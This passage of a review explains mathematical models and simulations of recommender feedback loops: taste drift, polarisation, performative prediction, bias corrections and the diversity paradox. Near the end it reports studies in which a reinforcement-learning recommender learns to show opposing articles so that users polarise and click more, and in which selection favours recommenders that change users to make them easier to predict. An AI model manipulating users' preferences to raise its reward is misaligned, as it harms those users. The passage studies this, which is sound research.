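Suppose η is 0.1 and the system shows the same item every time. A user whose liking for it starts at 0.2 reaches 0.91 after 25 showings and 0.999 after 50. A user who starts at −0.2 comes to dislike it just as strongly. Recommending well is then almost trivial, because the system can show anything the user mildly likes and her taste will adapt to it. High ratings would therefore be weak evidence that the system had identified her original tastes.

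Dean and Morgenstern describe a side effect they call mode collapse. If the system gives each user the item nearest their taste, and there are fewer items than users, then users who get the same item end up with the same taste. The small differences between people disappear, even if the population doesn't split into hostile groups.

Showing someone the items closest to her taste doesn't preserve that taste. If Ana's interests lie midway between baking and chemistry, a feed of only baking makes her lose interest in chemistry. A random mix of the two can keep her interests where they are. Dean and Morgenstern show how to calculate the right mix, provided that suitable items exist on all sides of her taste and that she becomes less impressionable over time. If she stays equally impressionable, her taste keeps fluctuating.

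The mix of recommended items has to suit the person. This result builds on earlier work, which found that biased assimilation drives a population to two opposite poles when everyone sees the same randomly chosen items. In a related result for social networks, Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) found in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* that contact between like-minded people polarises a society only if they also assimilate evidence in this biased way.

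### Many users and more than two opinions

Dana's recommender had only extreme articles to choose from. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, vary the number of stances available and simulate 500 users at once. They keep an anchor:

θₜ₊₁ = λ[wr + (1 − w)θₜ] + (1 − λ)θ₀

Here λ is the user's susceptibility and w is the share of the video she watches. She watches more of a video that is on her side, especially if both she and the video are far from neutral. The users never talk to one another, but each user's likes affect what the others see, because the system promotes videos that are popular overall.

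When videos took only two stances, −1 and +1, opinions moved strongly to the ends of the scale. With three to nine stances, one video tended to go viral and opinions gathered around it, which reduced polarisation, especially when a neutral video was available. With 11 or more, users could find something close to what they already thought, and opinions changed little. The extreme result in Dana's case may therefore be partly due to the lack of moderate items to recommend.

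A wide choice of videos did not always keep people from becoming more extreme, though. With 21 stances and a system that stuck more closely to its highest-scoring videos, the average squared opinion in an initially moderate population rose by about 69%. The moderating effect of neutral videos is also partly built into the model. Its rule has everyone watch half of a neutral video, whatever their opinion, so a feed of only neutral videos would shrink each person's opinion to about 18% of its initial value. Davidson and Ye acknowledge that their rule handles neutral content crudely.

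### When a taste runs away and what stops it

| Model | What pushes taste outwards | What holds it back | Where taste ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues | A feed that favours the more-clicked side | The anchor, and some opposing articles | Between the initial opinion and the feed's average stance |
| Jiang and colleagues | Clicks that raise interest by a steady amount | A constant supply of new items | Arbitrarily far from the start, unless new items arrive fast enough |
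| Kalimeris and colleagues | A drift added to every prediction | Nothing, though the drift fades | Ever stronger, at a falling rate |
| Dean and Morgenstern | Turning towards liked items and away from disliked ones | A random mix of items fitted to the person | At the item or its opposite, if the system repeats one item |
| Davidson and Ye | Watching more of agreeable, extreme videos | The anchor, and moderate or viral videos | From near the start to near an extreme, depending on the supply and the ranking |

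An anchor limits how far a person's opinion drifts because its pull grows as she moves away from her initial opinion, while the feed's pull can't exceed that of the most extreme item available. Without a most extreme item, the anchor could fail. Suppose a system always showed Dana something c times as extreme as her current opinion. Each round would multiply her opinion by β + γc and add the anchor's constant contribution. If c were above 1 + α/γ, which is 2 with her weights, the multiplier would be above 1 and her opinion would grow more extreme without limit.

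*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) studies a more general version with many connected users, several topics and no limit on how extreme content can be. Anchors keep opinions stable when there are no recommendations. A recommender that rewards engagement can make opinions unstable if its penalties for polarisation, overexposure and mismatched content are too weak. On a real platform there is a limit to how extreme content gets, so the practical danger is that a user ends up at that limit.

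The effect of recommendations may also change abruptly with their strength. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) describes a population that receives a constant recommendation towards some target. When the recommendation is weak, the model has a single resting point, where everyone agrees. As the strength increases, the model reaches a tipping point.

Boredom can reverse the direction of change, which saturation can't. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) models a form of boredom as hedonic adaptation, the tendency of satisfaction to return to a baseline. The paper contrasts this with the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often. Its equation for mere exposure moves taste a fixed fraction of the way towards each item, exactly as in Ana's case. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that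 boredom produces a balancing loop, but leave it out of their model.

### Which numbers come from people

None of the five models in the table uses rates of taste change estimated from users of a recommender system. Kalimeris and colleagues take initial tastes and item features from real film and song ratings but choose the drift function themselves. Rossi and colleagues try 116 combinations of weights without estimating any of them. Davidson and Ye set susceptibility (λ) at 0.9, then repeat their simulations at 0.2 and find similar patterns but much smaller effects. Under their rule, a feed of only videos at +1 moves someone from 0.2 to 0.92 if λ is 0.9, but only to 0.34 if λ is 0.2.

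The anchor has better support, because Davidson and Ye take it from the Friedkin–Johnsen model of social influence, which they say has extensive empirical backing. But that model describes how people influence one another, so the weights may differ when the influence comes from a feed.

Psychologists have measured some of the other effects directly. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, each extra view of an invented product raised its rated attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, or about 7% of the distance from the midpoint to the top. The increase was only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In other experiments, enjoyment fell with exposure, by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into a song, and by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings of paintings.

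These experiments support both a reinforcing and a balancing effect, but they can't show which is stronger over years of use. The measurements come from unfamiliar products, single songs, and pictures, so they are weak evidence about political opinions.

### Do the models predict too much radicalisation?

Trilling (2024), in *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, argues that typical models of filter bubbles and echo chambers, if extrapolated, predict that everyone would soon be fully radicalised. Recommender systems have been around for many years, and this has not happened. Trilling accepts that feedback loops exist but says they rarely reach that extreme because people get bored, effects level off, and many other things influence what people think. Curmei and colleagues cite research finding that real systems lack the strong extremism that theoretical models imply.

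Neither Kalimeris and colleagues nor Dean and Morgenstern tie a round to any length of real time, so the drift in their long-run results could be slow. But runaway drift that is still too slow to notice after a decade or more is much less worrying, and without an estimate of its speed, the models can't be used to forecast anything.

They could also say that modellers isolate one force on purpose. Rossi and colleagues note that recommendations are the only influence on the user in their model, and that friends and social ties might change the result. Adding such influences would make the models more realistic, but it would also replace the dramatic prediction with a question about how large the effect is. Trilling's argument has little force against an anchored model with low susceptibility, because a population that moved from 0.2 to 0.34 would not look radicalised.

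Averages can hide large changes in a few people. In the simulations by Kalimeris and colleagues, the most sensitive users drifted fastest. Trilling mentions that researchers have linked social media dynamics to the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar and the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but argues that such failures reveal little about how feedback loops typically behave. That can be true even if a few people change a lot. Finding out how many people are highly susceptible would require following individuals over time.

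The absence of mass radicalisation is also only weak evidence against mode collapse. If millions of listeners with slightly different tastes in jazz all came to prefer the same few albums, nobody would have become politically extreme, and surveys of polarisation would not detect the change.

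## Mathematical models in which only outcomes change

A recommender can settle into a lasting error even if nobody's tastes change. Suppose Emil's interest in a cooking series stays at 0.45. The system shows him the series if it estimates his interest at more than 0.5, and otherwise places it far down the page. As in Carla's case, showing the series raises his click rate by 0.2, and placing it far down the page lowers the rate by 0.2. After each round, the system uses that round's click rate as its new estimate.

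If the first estimate is 0.55, the system shows the series, Emil clicks 65% of the time, and the new estimate of 0.65 keeps the series on his screen. If the first estimate is 0.44, the system withholds the series, he clicks 25% of the time, and the new estimate of 0.25 keeps it off. Both predictions are self-confirming, meaning that each leads to the data that support it. The estimate of 0.44 was almost exactly right, but the new one is 0.2 too low. Even a perfect first estimate of 0.45 would fall to 0.25.

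Like Carla, anyone with an interest between 0.3 and 0.7 can end up in either state. About half of the users that Pagan and colleagues simulated start in that range.

Luck can move Emil from one state to the other because the system estimates click rates from a limited number of observations. Suppose it uses only his last ten chances to click. After a round in which it showed the series, the system has about a 25% chance of dropping it. After a round in which it withheld the series, the system has only a 2% chance of bringing it back. In the long run, it shows Emil the series about 7% of the time. With 100 chances per round, the chance of dropping the series falls well below 1%, and the chance of bringing it back is practically zero. More data of the same kind therefore makes the system less likely to change its first guess.

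### When retraining settles down

Researchers call predictions that affect their own targets performative. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of them. Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model, so D(φ) stands for the features and outcomes that appear once a platform deploys a model with parameters φ. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data that it brings about:

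PR(φ) = E[loss(z; φ)], with z drawn from D(φ).

Changing φ changes both the predictions and the data used to judge them.

Pagan and colleagues point out that this framework covers every kind of feedback loop, including those that change tastes. But the basic version assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the platform deploys it. That assumption fits Emil, whose clicks depend only on what is on his screen now, but not a user whose taste shifts a little further with every recommendation. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies a narrower case that closely matches the outcome loop, in which only the outcome changes, and only in response to the prediction.

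Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their theory with a biased coin, and the same formulas apply to Ana and Ben, whose tastes are 0.7 and 0.3. The model predicts a click rate of 0.5 + φ for Ana and 0.5 − φ for Ben. Suppose these predictions push their actual click rates to 0.7 + 0.2φ and 0.3 − 0.2φ. A model fitted before the system had any influence has φ = 0.2. Once the platform deploys it, Ana clicks 74% of the time, so retraining gives φ = 0.24. The next two rounds of retraining give 0.248 and 0.2496, and φ eventually settles at 0.25.

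The model now predicts 75% for Ana, and she clicks 75% of the time. It is performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. But Ana's taste is still 0.7. Stability means that the predictions match the clicks they help to cause, but they need not match tastes.

A stable model may not have the lowest performative risk either. The model with the lowest risk, called performatively optimal, has φ = 1/3 in this example if the loss is the squared error. It predicts about 83% for Ana, who then clicks only 77% of the time. This prediction is less accurate than the stable model's, but it pushes Ana's click rate closer to 100% and Ben's closer to 0%, so both are easier to predict. The average squared error falls from 0.1875 to about 0.183. A platform that minimised performative risk would therefore overstate both people's interests and their lack of interest.

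*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives the more extreme result that a predictor can pass a demanding calibration test on the outcomes it shapes and still have the highest possible performative risk. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 65% chance happen 65% of the time. Both of Emil's states would pass such a test.

Whether retraining settles at all depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, which is how far one would have to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness constant β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and a strongly curved loss has one clearly best model. Retraining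 converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error of a single predicted number, β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which means that raising the prediction by 0.1 must move the click rate by less than 0.1. This is the same requirement as ab < 1 in the simple loop of extra exposure and extra clicks. In Ana's case the ratio is 0.2, so the distance from the stable model falls from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is not met.

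### Why a threshold breaks the guarantee

In Emil's case the loss is smooth, but the click rate jumps at the threshold. An estimate of 0.499 leads to a click rate of 0.25, and an estimate of 0.501 leads to 0.65. The click rates differ by 0.4, which is 200 times the difference between the estimates. This ratio grows without limit as the two estimates approach the threshold from opposite sides, so no finite ε can describe the system and the convergence theorem does not apply.

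The system has two stable points for Emil, and the first estimate decides which one it reaches. If prominence instead made him less likely to click, there would be none. The system would show the series, measure a click rate of 0.25, withhold the series, measure a rate of 0.65 and show it again, repeating the cycle indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues use a self-defeating threshold example of this kind to show that a stable model may not exist.

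Choosing items partly at random can fix the problem. Suppose the probability that the system shows the series rises gradually with its estimate, following an S-shaped curve from 38% at 0.4 to 62% at 0.6. The estimate for Emil then settles at about 0.40 from any starting point, with an error of 0.05 instead of 0.2. However, the system sometimes shows people items they like less and leaves out items they like more.

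### Finding the better item despite strong feedback

The condition ε < 1 suggests that retraining can be trusted only when the system's influence is fairly weak. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. He assumes that part of each outcome, such as the quality of a video, does not depend on the model, and that the rest is proportional to the model's prediction.

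Suppose quality contributes 10% of a video's outcome and the prediction 90%. Video A has a quality of 0.6 and video B a quality of 0.4, but the system starts with predictions of 0.3 and 0.7. Each retraining replaces a prediction with 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × the old prediction. The system ranks the videos in the wrong order for ten rounds, then correctly from the eleventh, because each retraining moves the predictions toward the videos' quality and removes a tenth of the remaining error.

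If predictions influence outcomes so strongly that the predictions would grow without limit, a penalty on large predictions can keep them stable. Hardt shows that retraining then recovers the "direction" of the stable part, so the items are in the right order but the level of the predictions may be wrong. In the example of Ana and Ben, the stable model correctly ranks Ana above Ben but exaggerates the gap between them by a quarter.

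Emil's threshold falls outside this result because his clicks jump instead of rising in proportion to the prediction. The ranking can also go wrong if some items respond more to promotion than others. Suppose the stable part of one video's outcome is 0.3, and its eye-catching thumbnail adds half of the system's prediction. Its outcome settles at 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. It then ranks higher than a better video with a stable part of 0.4, which settles at 0.5 because promotion adds only a fifth of the prediction. Hardt allows for such differences and accepts that the stable model may no longer rank items by quality. This seems to seriously limit any claim that retraining finds the best items, since promotion probably doesn't help every item equally.

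The same mathematics can measure the strength of the feedback from two rounds of retraining. In Ana's case, φ rose by 0.04 and then by 0.008. Dividing the second change by the first gives a feedback strength of 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 times the first value of φ from the second gives 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2, which corresponds to her taste of 0.7. The calculation works only if nothing else changes between rounds. If her taste had also changed, the ratio would reflect both that change and the feedback.

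### How far a platform can move outcomes

The performatively optimal model gained accuracy by changing what Ana and Ben did. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, call this steering, as opposed to learning from people's behaviour as it is. They define a platform's performative power as the largest average change it could cause:

P = max over f of (1/N) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

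Here z(u) is the current data on user u, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the platform took action f, and dist measures the distance between them. If Emil were the only user, z were his click rate, and the only actions were to show or withhold the series, the platform's performative power would be 0.4. Hardt and colleagues prove that a platform with little performative power cannot do much better by steering users than by fitting a model to past data.

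Nobody can try every possible action, but the measured effect of any one action gives a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues use a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which compared adverts whose scores narrowly won the top slot with adverts that narrowly missed it. The top slot added 0.0048 clicks per impression, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of about 0.023. Applying this figure to a whole population assumes that what one person sees does not affect what another clicks.

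Performative power depends on what z measures. If z is clicks or watch time, performative power combines the effects of both loops, because a person may watch more when their tastes change or just when the platform shows them different items. If z is people's answers to questions about their interests, it would come closer to measuring power over tastes. Hardt and colleagues also stress that power is not the same as harm. A platform that could double the audience for good films would have a great deal of power.

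### Separating being seen from being liked

Click models are an older way to correct for the position of an item. In the simplest version, someone clicks on an item if they see it and find it relevant:

P(click) = P(seen) × P(relevant).

Suppose 90% of users see the top slot and 30% see the fifth. If 18% of users click the video in the top slot and 12% click the one in the fifth, dividing by the chance of being seen gives a relevance of 20% for the top video and 40% for the fifth. The fifth video is therefore the better match, even though it gets fewer clicks.

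It is hard to find out how likely people are to see each position. Random ordering is the cleanest way, because on average it puts equally good items in every position. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) uses hotel searches on Expedia, about 30% of which returned results in random order. An item's position may also vary by accident. In the search engine simulated in *Position bias in features* (2024), each search draws ten candidates at random, so a document's position depends on its competitors. Documents with very high or very low scores change position less, so their clicks are the hardest to correct for position.

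The multiplication is an assumption too. Emil's click rate is 2.6 times as high when the system shows the series as when it withholds it (0.65 against 0.25). For someone with a taste of 0.7, the same push of 0.2 gives a ratio of 1.8. No single pair of viewing probabilities fits both people, so a click model would misjudge at least one of them. It would also misjudge people if they trusted the top slot and clicked on items there that they would otherwise ignore.

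### Weighting the people who rarely saw an item

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for who had the chance to respond. It weights each response by the inverse of the propensity, which is the probability that the system showed the item to that person.

Suppose a recommender system serves 100 keen bakers and 100 other people. When shown a new baking film, 80% of the bakers and 20% of the others click on it, so showing it to everyone would produce a click rate of 50%. But the system shows the film to each baker with probability 0.9 and to each of the others with probability 0.1. On average, 90 bakers see it and 72 of them click, while 10 of the others see it and 2 click. The raw click rate is 74%. Weighting each click by the inverse of the probability that the person was shown the film gives 72/0.9 + 2/0.1 = 100 clicks among 200 people, which is the correct 50%.

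Small propensities make the estimate unstable. If three of the ten others had clicked instead of two, the estimate would have been 55%, and with one click it would have been 45%. If the system had never shown the film to the others, weighting could not have made up for the missing data.

The method measures how people respond when the system shows them an item, which may differ from their taste. For Emil, it gives 0.65, because it counts only clicks from rounds in which the series was on his screen. To measure the push itself, the platform would have to withhold the series at random in some rounds and compare his click rate in those rounds with his rate in the others. The difference would be 0.4, but it would not show where his taste lies between 0.25 and 0.65. The midpoint is correct here only because the example makes the upward and downward pushes equal.

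### Correcting a system that keeps retraining

Ordinary weighting deals with a single round of data. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) extends it to many rounds. In its example, one user likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. If the system happens to show both users drama first, both rate it highly and get more drama, so the system treats them as having the same tastes.

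In this model, past ratings affect the next recommendation only through the system's current estimates of what people like. It is therefore enough to weight each rating by the inverse of the probability that the system would make that recommendation, given its estimates at the time, so that ratings of unlikely recommendations count for more. The platform can calculate these probabilities because it made the recommendations, but outsiders usually can't.

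Some probabilities may be zero, for instance because the platform never recommends the same film to someone twice. In those cases, Krauth and colleagues use the person's responses from rounds in which the system could have recommended the film. In one simulation with fixed tastes, the mean squared error of predicted ratings was 2.00 without a correction, 1.90 with the best earlier method and 1.82 with theirs.

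| Method | What it recovers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Click model | How often people click on an item once they have seen it | The chance of being seen in each position, and no effect of position on liking |
| Inverse propensity weighting | The click rate if the system showed the item to everyone | Correct propensities, all above zero |
| Krauth and colleagues | Responses to recommendations, over many rounds of retraining | A chance of recommending each item to each user in some round, responses that stay the same over time, and no influence of one recommendation on the response to another |
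| Hardt's two-step calculation | The part of the outcome that does not depend on the prediction | A response proportional to the prediction, and no other changes between rounds |

The last requirement of Krauth and colleagues' method is demanding for a feed, where items compete for attention.

### What a correction can do once a taste has moved

All four methods estimate something about the person who produced the data. If recommendations really have moved Ana's taste for baking videos from 0.7 to 0.9, her recent clicks come from someone with a taste of 0.9, and no weighting can turn them into the clicks of someone with a taste of 0.7.

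Mixing old and new data doesn't help. If half of Ana's clicks come from before the change and half from after it, a model that assumes her taste is fixed will estimate 0.8, which is wrong for both periods. Krauth and colleagues suggest letting the model's estimate of taste vary with time. The estimate would then reach 0.9, but it would not show whether the recommendations changed Ana's taste, because their causal diagram has no arrow from recommendations to true preferences.

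If the platform kept her early clicks, it could estimate that her taste used to be 0.7, but even an accurate estimate would not restore that taste. To try to restore it, the platform would have to change what it shows her, without knowing whether her taste would return or whether she would want it to.

### How well the corrections have been tested

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, cites methods for estimating a model's influence without random assignment and for building classifiers that resist the resulting drift. For recommender systems, the review by Stoecker and colleagues found that 17 of the 24 studies that tested a correction over repeated rounds changed how the model learns, for example by reweighting its data. That review selected studies of loops in which the system collects data only on what it recommends, so its evidence is mostly about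 missing responses and less about responses that the recommendations themselves have raised or lowered.

Stoecker and colleagues also found no widely shared simulator, which makes it hard to compare corrections. More than half of the studies evaluated their correction only by performance, and click-through rate was among the most popular measures. That is a poor test for an outcome loop, because a more accurate model can get fewer clicks. If a correction lowered Ana's estimate from 0.9 to her true taste of 0.7, baking videos might move down her screen and she might click less. A platform that judged the correction by counting clicks in a live test would then reject the more accurate model.

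## Simulations of users and recommenders over many rounds

When many users share one recommender, each person's choices affect what the others see, and the equations soon become unmanageable. Researchers therefore write rules for how users choose and how the system learns, simulate both together for many rounds, and change one rule at a time to see what difference it makes. These simulations can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect, but not that it operates on a real platform, a limitation that also applies to Pagan and colleagues' simulation.

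The most important rules in these simulations concern users' tastes. Simulated users may have fixed tastes, repeat their past choices, or come to like what the system shows them.

### Fixed tastes and converging choices

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulate 100 users whose tastes never change. Each item would give each user a certain utility, V, between 0 and 1. The user can foresee only part of it:

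V = P + Q

Here P is the part of V that the user knows in advance, and Q is the part they discover by consuming the item. P makes up 98% of V on average, so these users know their own tastes very well. The platform is given neither P nor Q.

In each round, every user picks one item they have not had before. They choose the item with the highest value of P × n^(−0.8), where P is the utility they expect from the item and n is its position in the recommended list. The factor n^(−0.8) is 1 for the top item, 0.57 for the second and 0.28 for the fifth. Suppose Ana expects a utility of 0.30 from the top item and 0.50 from the second. Their scores are 0.30 and 0.287, so she picks the top item even though she expects to like the second more. If the platform then treats her choice as evidence of her taste, the result is an outcome loop.

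Chaney and colleagues compare two training schedules of 100 rounds each. In one, the system shows only new items for 50 rounds, trains once and then runs for another 50. In the other, it shows new items for ten rounds and then retrains every round for the remaining 90. They test four common methods, which rank items by popularity, descriptive tags, friends' choices or matrix factorisation. For comparison, they run a random recommender and an ideal one that uses everyone's true utilities.

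Chaney and colleagues measure how alike two users' choices are with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users have consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If Ana and Ben have each watched ten videos and have four in common, they have watched 16 different videos between them, so the index is 4/16 = 0.25. Some overlap is desirable because people share tastes, so the researchers subtract the overlap that the ideal recommender would produce.

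After a single round of training, users became slightly more similar than their tastes justified, but this excess similarity then faded. With repeated retraining, every method except random recommendation produced excess similarity that kept growing, and users got no matching gain in utility.

The schedules probably have different effects because a system that trains once loses influence as users run through its best suggestions. It can recommend only items that existed when it was trained, and users never take the same item twice. A system that retrains keeps learning from choices like Ana's. It recommends the item she picked to people who resemble her, and some of them pick it because it is at the top of their lists too.

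Under every method, the users who lost the most compared with the ideal recommender tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to those of their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the system may represent people with unusual tastes poorly and push them towards what the majority chooses. This correlation across users fits that explanation but does not test it directly. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the data to account for past recommendations raised utility and reduced the excess similarity.

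Consumption can converge even when users do not choose by taste. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach) starts with real data on films, music and products. Its simulated users then pick one of their top 30 recommendations completely at random and usually rate it about four out of five. The system retrains after every round. Over 50 rounds, consumption became more concentrated on a few items under nearly all the algorithms.

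The effect was strong on data from Epinions, a product-review site. Each round added 8,485 ratings to a catalogue of 8,462 items, so spreading recommendations evenly would have added about one rating per item. The average popularity of recommended items rose much faster than that. On a large film dataset, re-ranking the lists to favour less popular items reduced the bias towards popular items throughout the simulation, but only at strong settings. Re-ranking could do very little on Epinions.

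Real people don't choose at random from a list of 30 items. But if random choices can make users' consumption converge, then increasingly similar consumption on a platform is weak evidence that its users' tastes have converged.

### The diversity paradox

A recommender can make each person's consumption more varied while making everyone's combined consumption less varied, which researchers call the diversity paradox. Suppose three friends each play songs ten times a month, each from a different band and no other. Each band gets a third of the plays. If a recommender then leads all three friends to give half of their plays to the same fourth band, each friend listens to two bands instead of one, but the fourth band gets half of all plays.

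Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) reproduced this pattern in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, using purchase records from 2,191 Amazon customers. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) extends the work, using purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of Last.fm, a music service. In both papers, simulated users are active on the same days as the real ones and take the same number of items, so the simulation decides only which items they take. It runs for two years, and the recommender retrains every month.

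The main setting is the adoption rate, η, the probability that a user takes the next item from the recommended list. At η = 0.2, users take one item in five from the list and choose the rest on their own. At η = 0, they ignore the recommender.

Barlacchi and colleagues measure diversity with the Gini coefficient, where a lower value means more diversity. A person's coefficient is 0 if they have taken each of their items equally often, and it approaches 1 as a single item comes to dominate a large collection. In the 2025 study, the average individual coefficient after two years was 11% to 35% lower at full adoption than at none, depending on the algorithm. The collective coefficient, which covers everyone's purchases together, rose with adoption for most algorithms. The researchers note that this agrees with a field experiment at an online retailer.

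The 2026 study found the same fall in individual coefficients on Last.fm, but only a mild one on Amazon. Collective concentration on Amazon rose substantially for several algorithms, from 0.71 to 0.95 in one case. With that algorithm, coffee sales were 36% higher at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, and sales of electrical outlets were 86% lower.

All these figures compare adoption rates at the end of the simulation. Barlacchi and colleagues also tracked individual diversity over time, and it fell month after month at every adoption rate. In an invented example, the coefficient might rise from 0.50 to 0.60 among people who ignore recommendations and from 0.40 to 0.50 among people who always follow them. The followers would end with more varied consumption than the others, but both groups' consumption would be less varied than at the start.

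Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent gain in individual diversity illusory, which seems too strong. Comparing adoption rates isolates the effect of following the recommender, because the rest of the set-up is the same, whereas the comparison over time also includes everything else that happens in two years. The decline over time occurs even at an adoption rate of zero, where the recommender influences no one and so can't be the cause.

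### How past purchases create a habit

The rule for independent choices is one likely cause of the decline. Users who choose for themselves pick from a pool of items they are aware of. Of these items, 40% are the most popular overall, 40% are the ones the user has bought most often, and 20% are chosen at random from items new to the user. The rule therefore builds in habit from the start. Someone who bought a lot of coffee and then stopped for six months would probably still have it in the pool, whereas in real life, such a break might end the habit.

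Within the pool, the probability of choosing an item grows exponentially with its utility:

V = c + G · log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + noise

Here s is the item's popularity, λ sets a bonus for rare items, c is the user's average number of interactions, and G is the user's own Gini coefficient. Since c is the same for every item, it doesn't affect which one the user picks. None of the other terms measures whether the user likes a particular item, so individual taste enters the rule for independent choices only through the user's past purchases.

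The formula also creates a reinforcing loop even without a recommender. People whose purchases are more concentrated have a higher G, so they give more weight to popularity. Suppose one item has 100 past sales and another has 10. If we ignore the rarity bonus and the noise, and set randomness to its average value of 1, a user with G = 0.3 is about 1.9 times as likely to choose the more popular item as the other one, and a user with G = 0.6 is about 3.8 times as likely.

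This habit also helps explain why following recommendations appears to diversify shoppers' choices. The alternative in the simulation is a pool in which old favourites and bestsellers make up 80% of the items. Compared with shoppers who explored more on their own, those following the same recommender might appear to choose from a narrower range. An earlier simulation that Holzleitner and colleagues describe found that relying more on recommendations reduced the diversity of consumption.

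Habit in the choice rule can't fully explain the decline, because diversity also fell at full adoption, where nobody uses that rule. The recommender learns from people's past purchases, so it may reproduce their habits. Part of the decline may also come from the measure. The Gini coefficient, as Barlacchi and colleagues define it, covers a person's whole purchase history and includes only items they have bought at least once. Suppose that every month a customer buys coffee and one item she has never bought before. Her coefficient rises from 0.36 after six months to 0.47 after two and a half years, so her measured diversity falls even though her behaviour hasn't changed.

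Calculating the coefficient separately for each month's purchases would remove most of this problem. But a simulation without a separate variable for taste still could not show whether the users' tastes had changed.

### Why planning ahead can reward changing people

A recommender trained only to get the next click may change users' tastes by accident. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward over many steps, so the system can choose a recommendation that loses clicks today but leads to more later, for example by changing the user's tastes.

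*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) demonstrates this with a system that shows a user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that an article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They base this on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

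Showing this user 30 left-wing articles produces 12 clicks on average. Suppose that showing seven right-wing articles first raises the user's left-wing click rate to 75%. Those seven articles get 0.7 clicks on average and the remaining 23, all left-wing, get 17.25, for a total of about 18. A system that maximized only the next click would not show the right-wing articles, because a right-wing article initially gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing one.

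Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Their system had no direct access to users' tastes and used only the numbers of articles shown and clicked, but it found a similar plan by trial and error. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. It then showed mostly right-wing articles until about halfway through and left-wing articles after that. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It gave the centrist articles that matched their existing taste, because the rules gave it no way to polarise a centrist.

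Under one definition, a recommender system exploits user tampering if it would have learned to recommend something else had its recommendations not affected users' tastes. One of the main advantages of simulation is that researchers can remove this effect by deleting the rule that makes recommendations change tastes, which they can't do with real users.

A much cruder system, which recommended ten articles at random and then stayed with the source that had the highest click rate, got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative plan even though a safer one worked about as well. But the crude system also shows some opposing articles during its random phase, so part of its success may come from the same polarisation.

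The plan depends on opposing articles pushing readers away from the views in them. In Rossi and colleagues' model, articles pull readers towards the side they favour, so seven right-wing articles would make a left-wing reader less keen on left-wing news. A system that planned ahead could still gain from shifting tastes in that model, because readers with extreme opinions click more, but it would shift them by showing readers more of what they already agreed with.

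Long-run incentives can also appear when nobody intends the system to plan ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system can improve its predictions either by learning more about its users or by changing them to make them easier to predict. Their simulated news recommender is trained only to predict the next click. Each article it puts at the top increases the user's interest in the article's topic, and users who like what they see use the service more.

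Krueger and colleagues ran this recommender with and without a second layer of training. The second layer trains 20 copies of the recommender at once and, after every ten steps, replaces the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. A copy that happens to make its users more predictable is then more likely to survive, even though it never plans ahead. With the second layer, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests changed sooner and by more. The user base also changed faster and usually ended up with a single type of user, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from losing users who were harder to predict.

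Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the changes in taste into the simulation. They found that selection made those changes larger and faster, but only in fairly accurate systems. Below about 60% accuracy, the selected systems changed users less than the ordinary ones did. But similar selection may well happen in practice. A company that runs several versions of its recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks also favors any version that made its users easier to please, whatever that version was trained to do.

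### Learning how tastes change from past behaviour

In these simulations, the researchers decide how recommendations affect taste. Carroll and colleagues instead try to learn this effect from a platform's logs.

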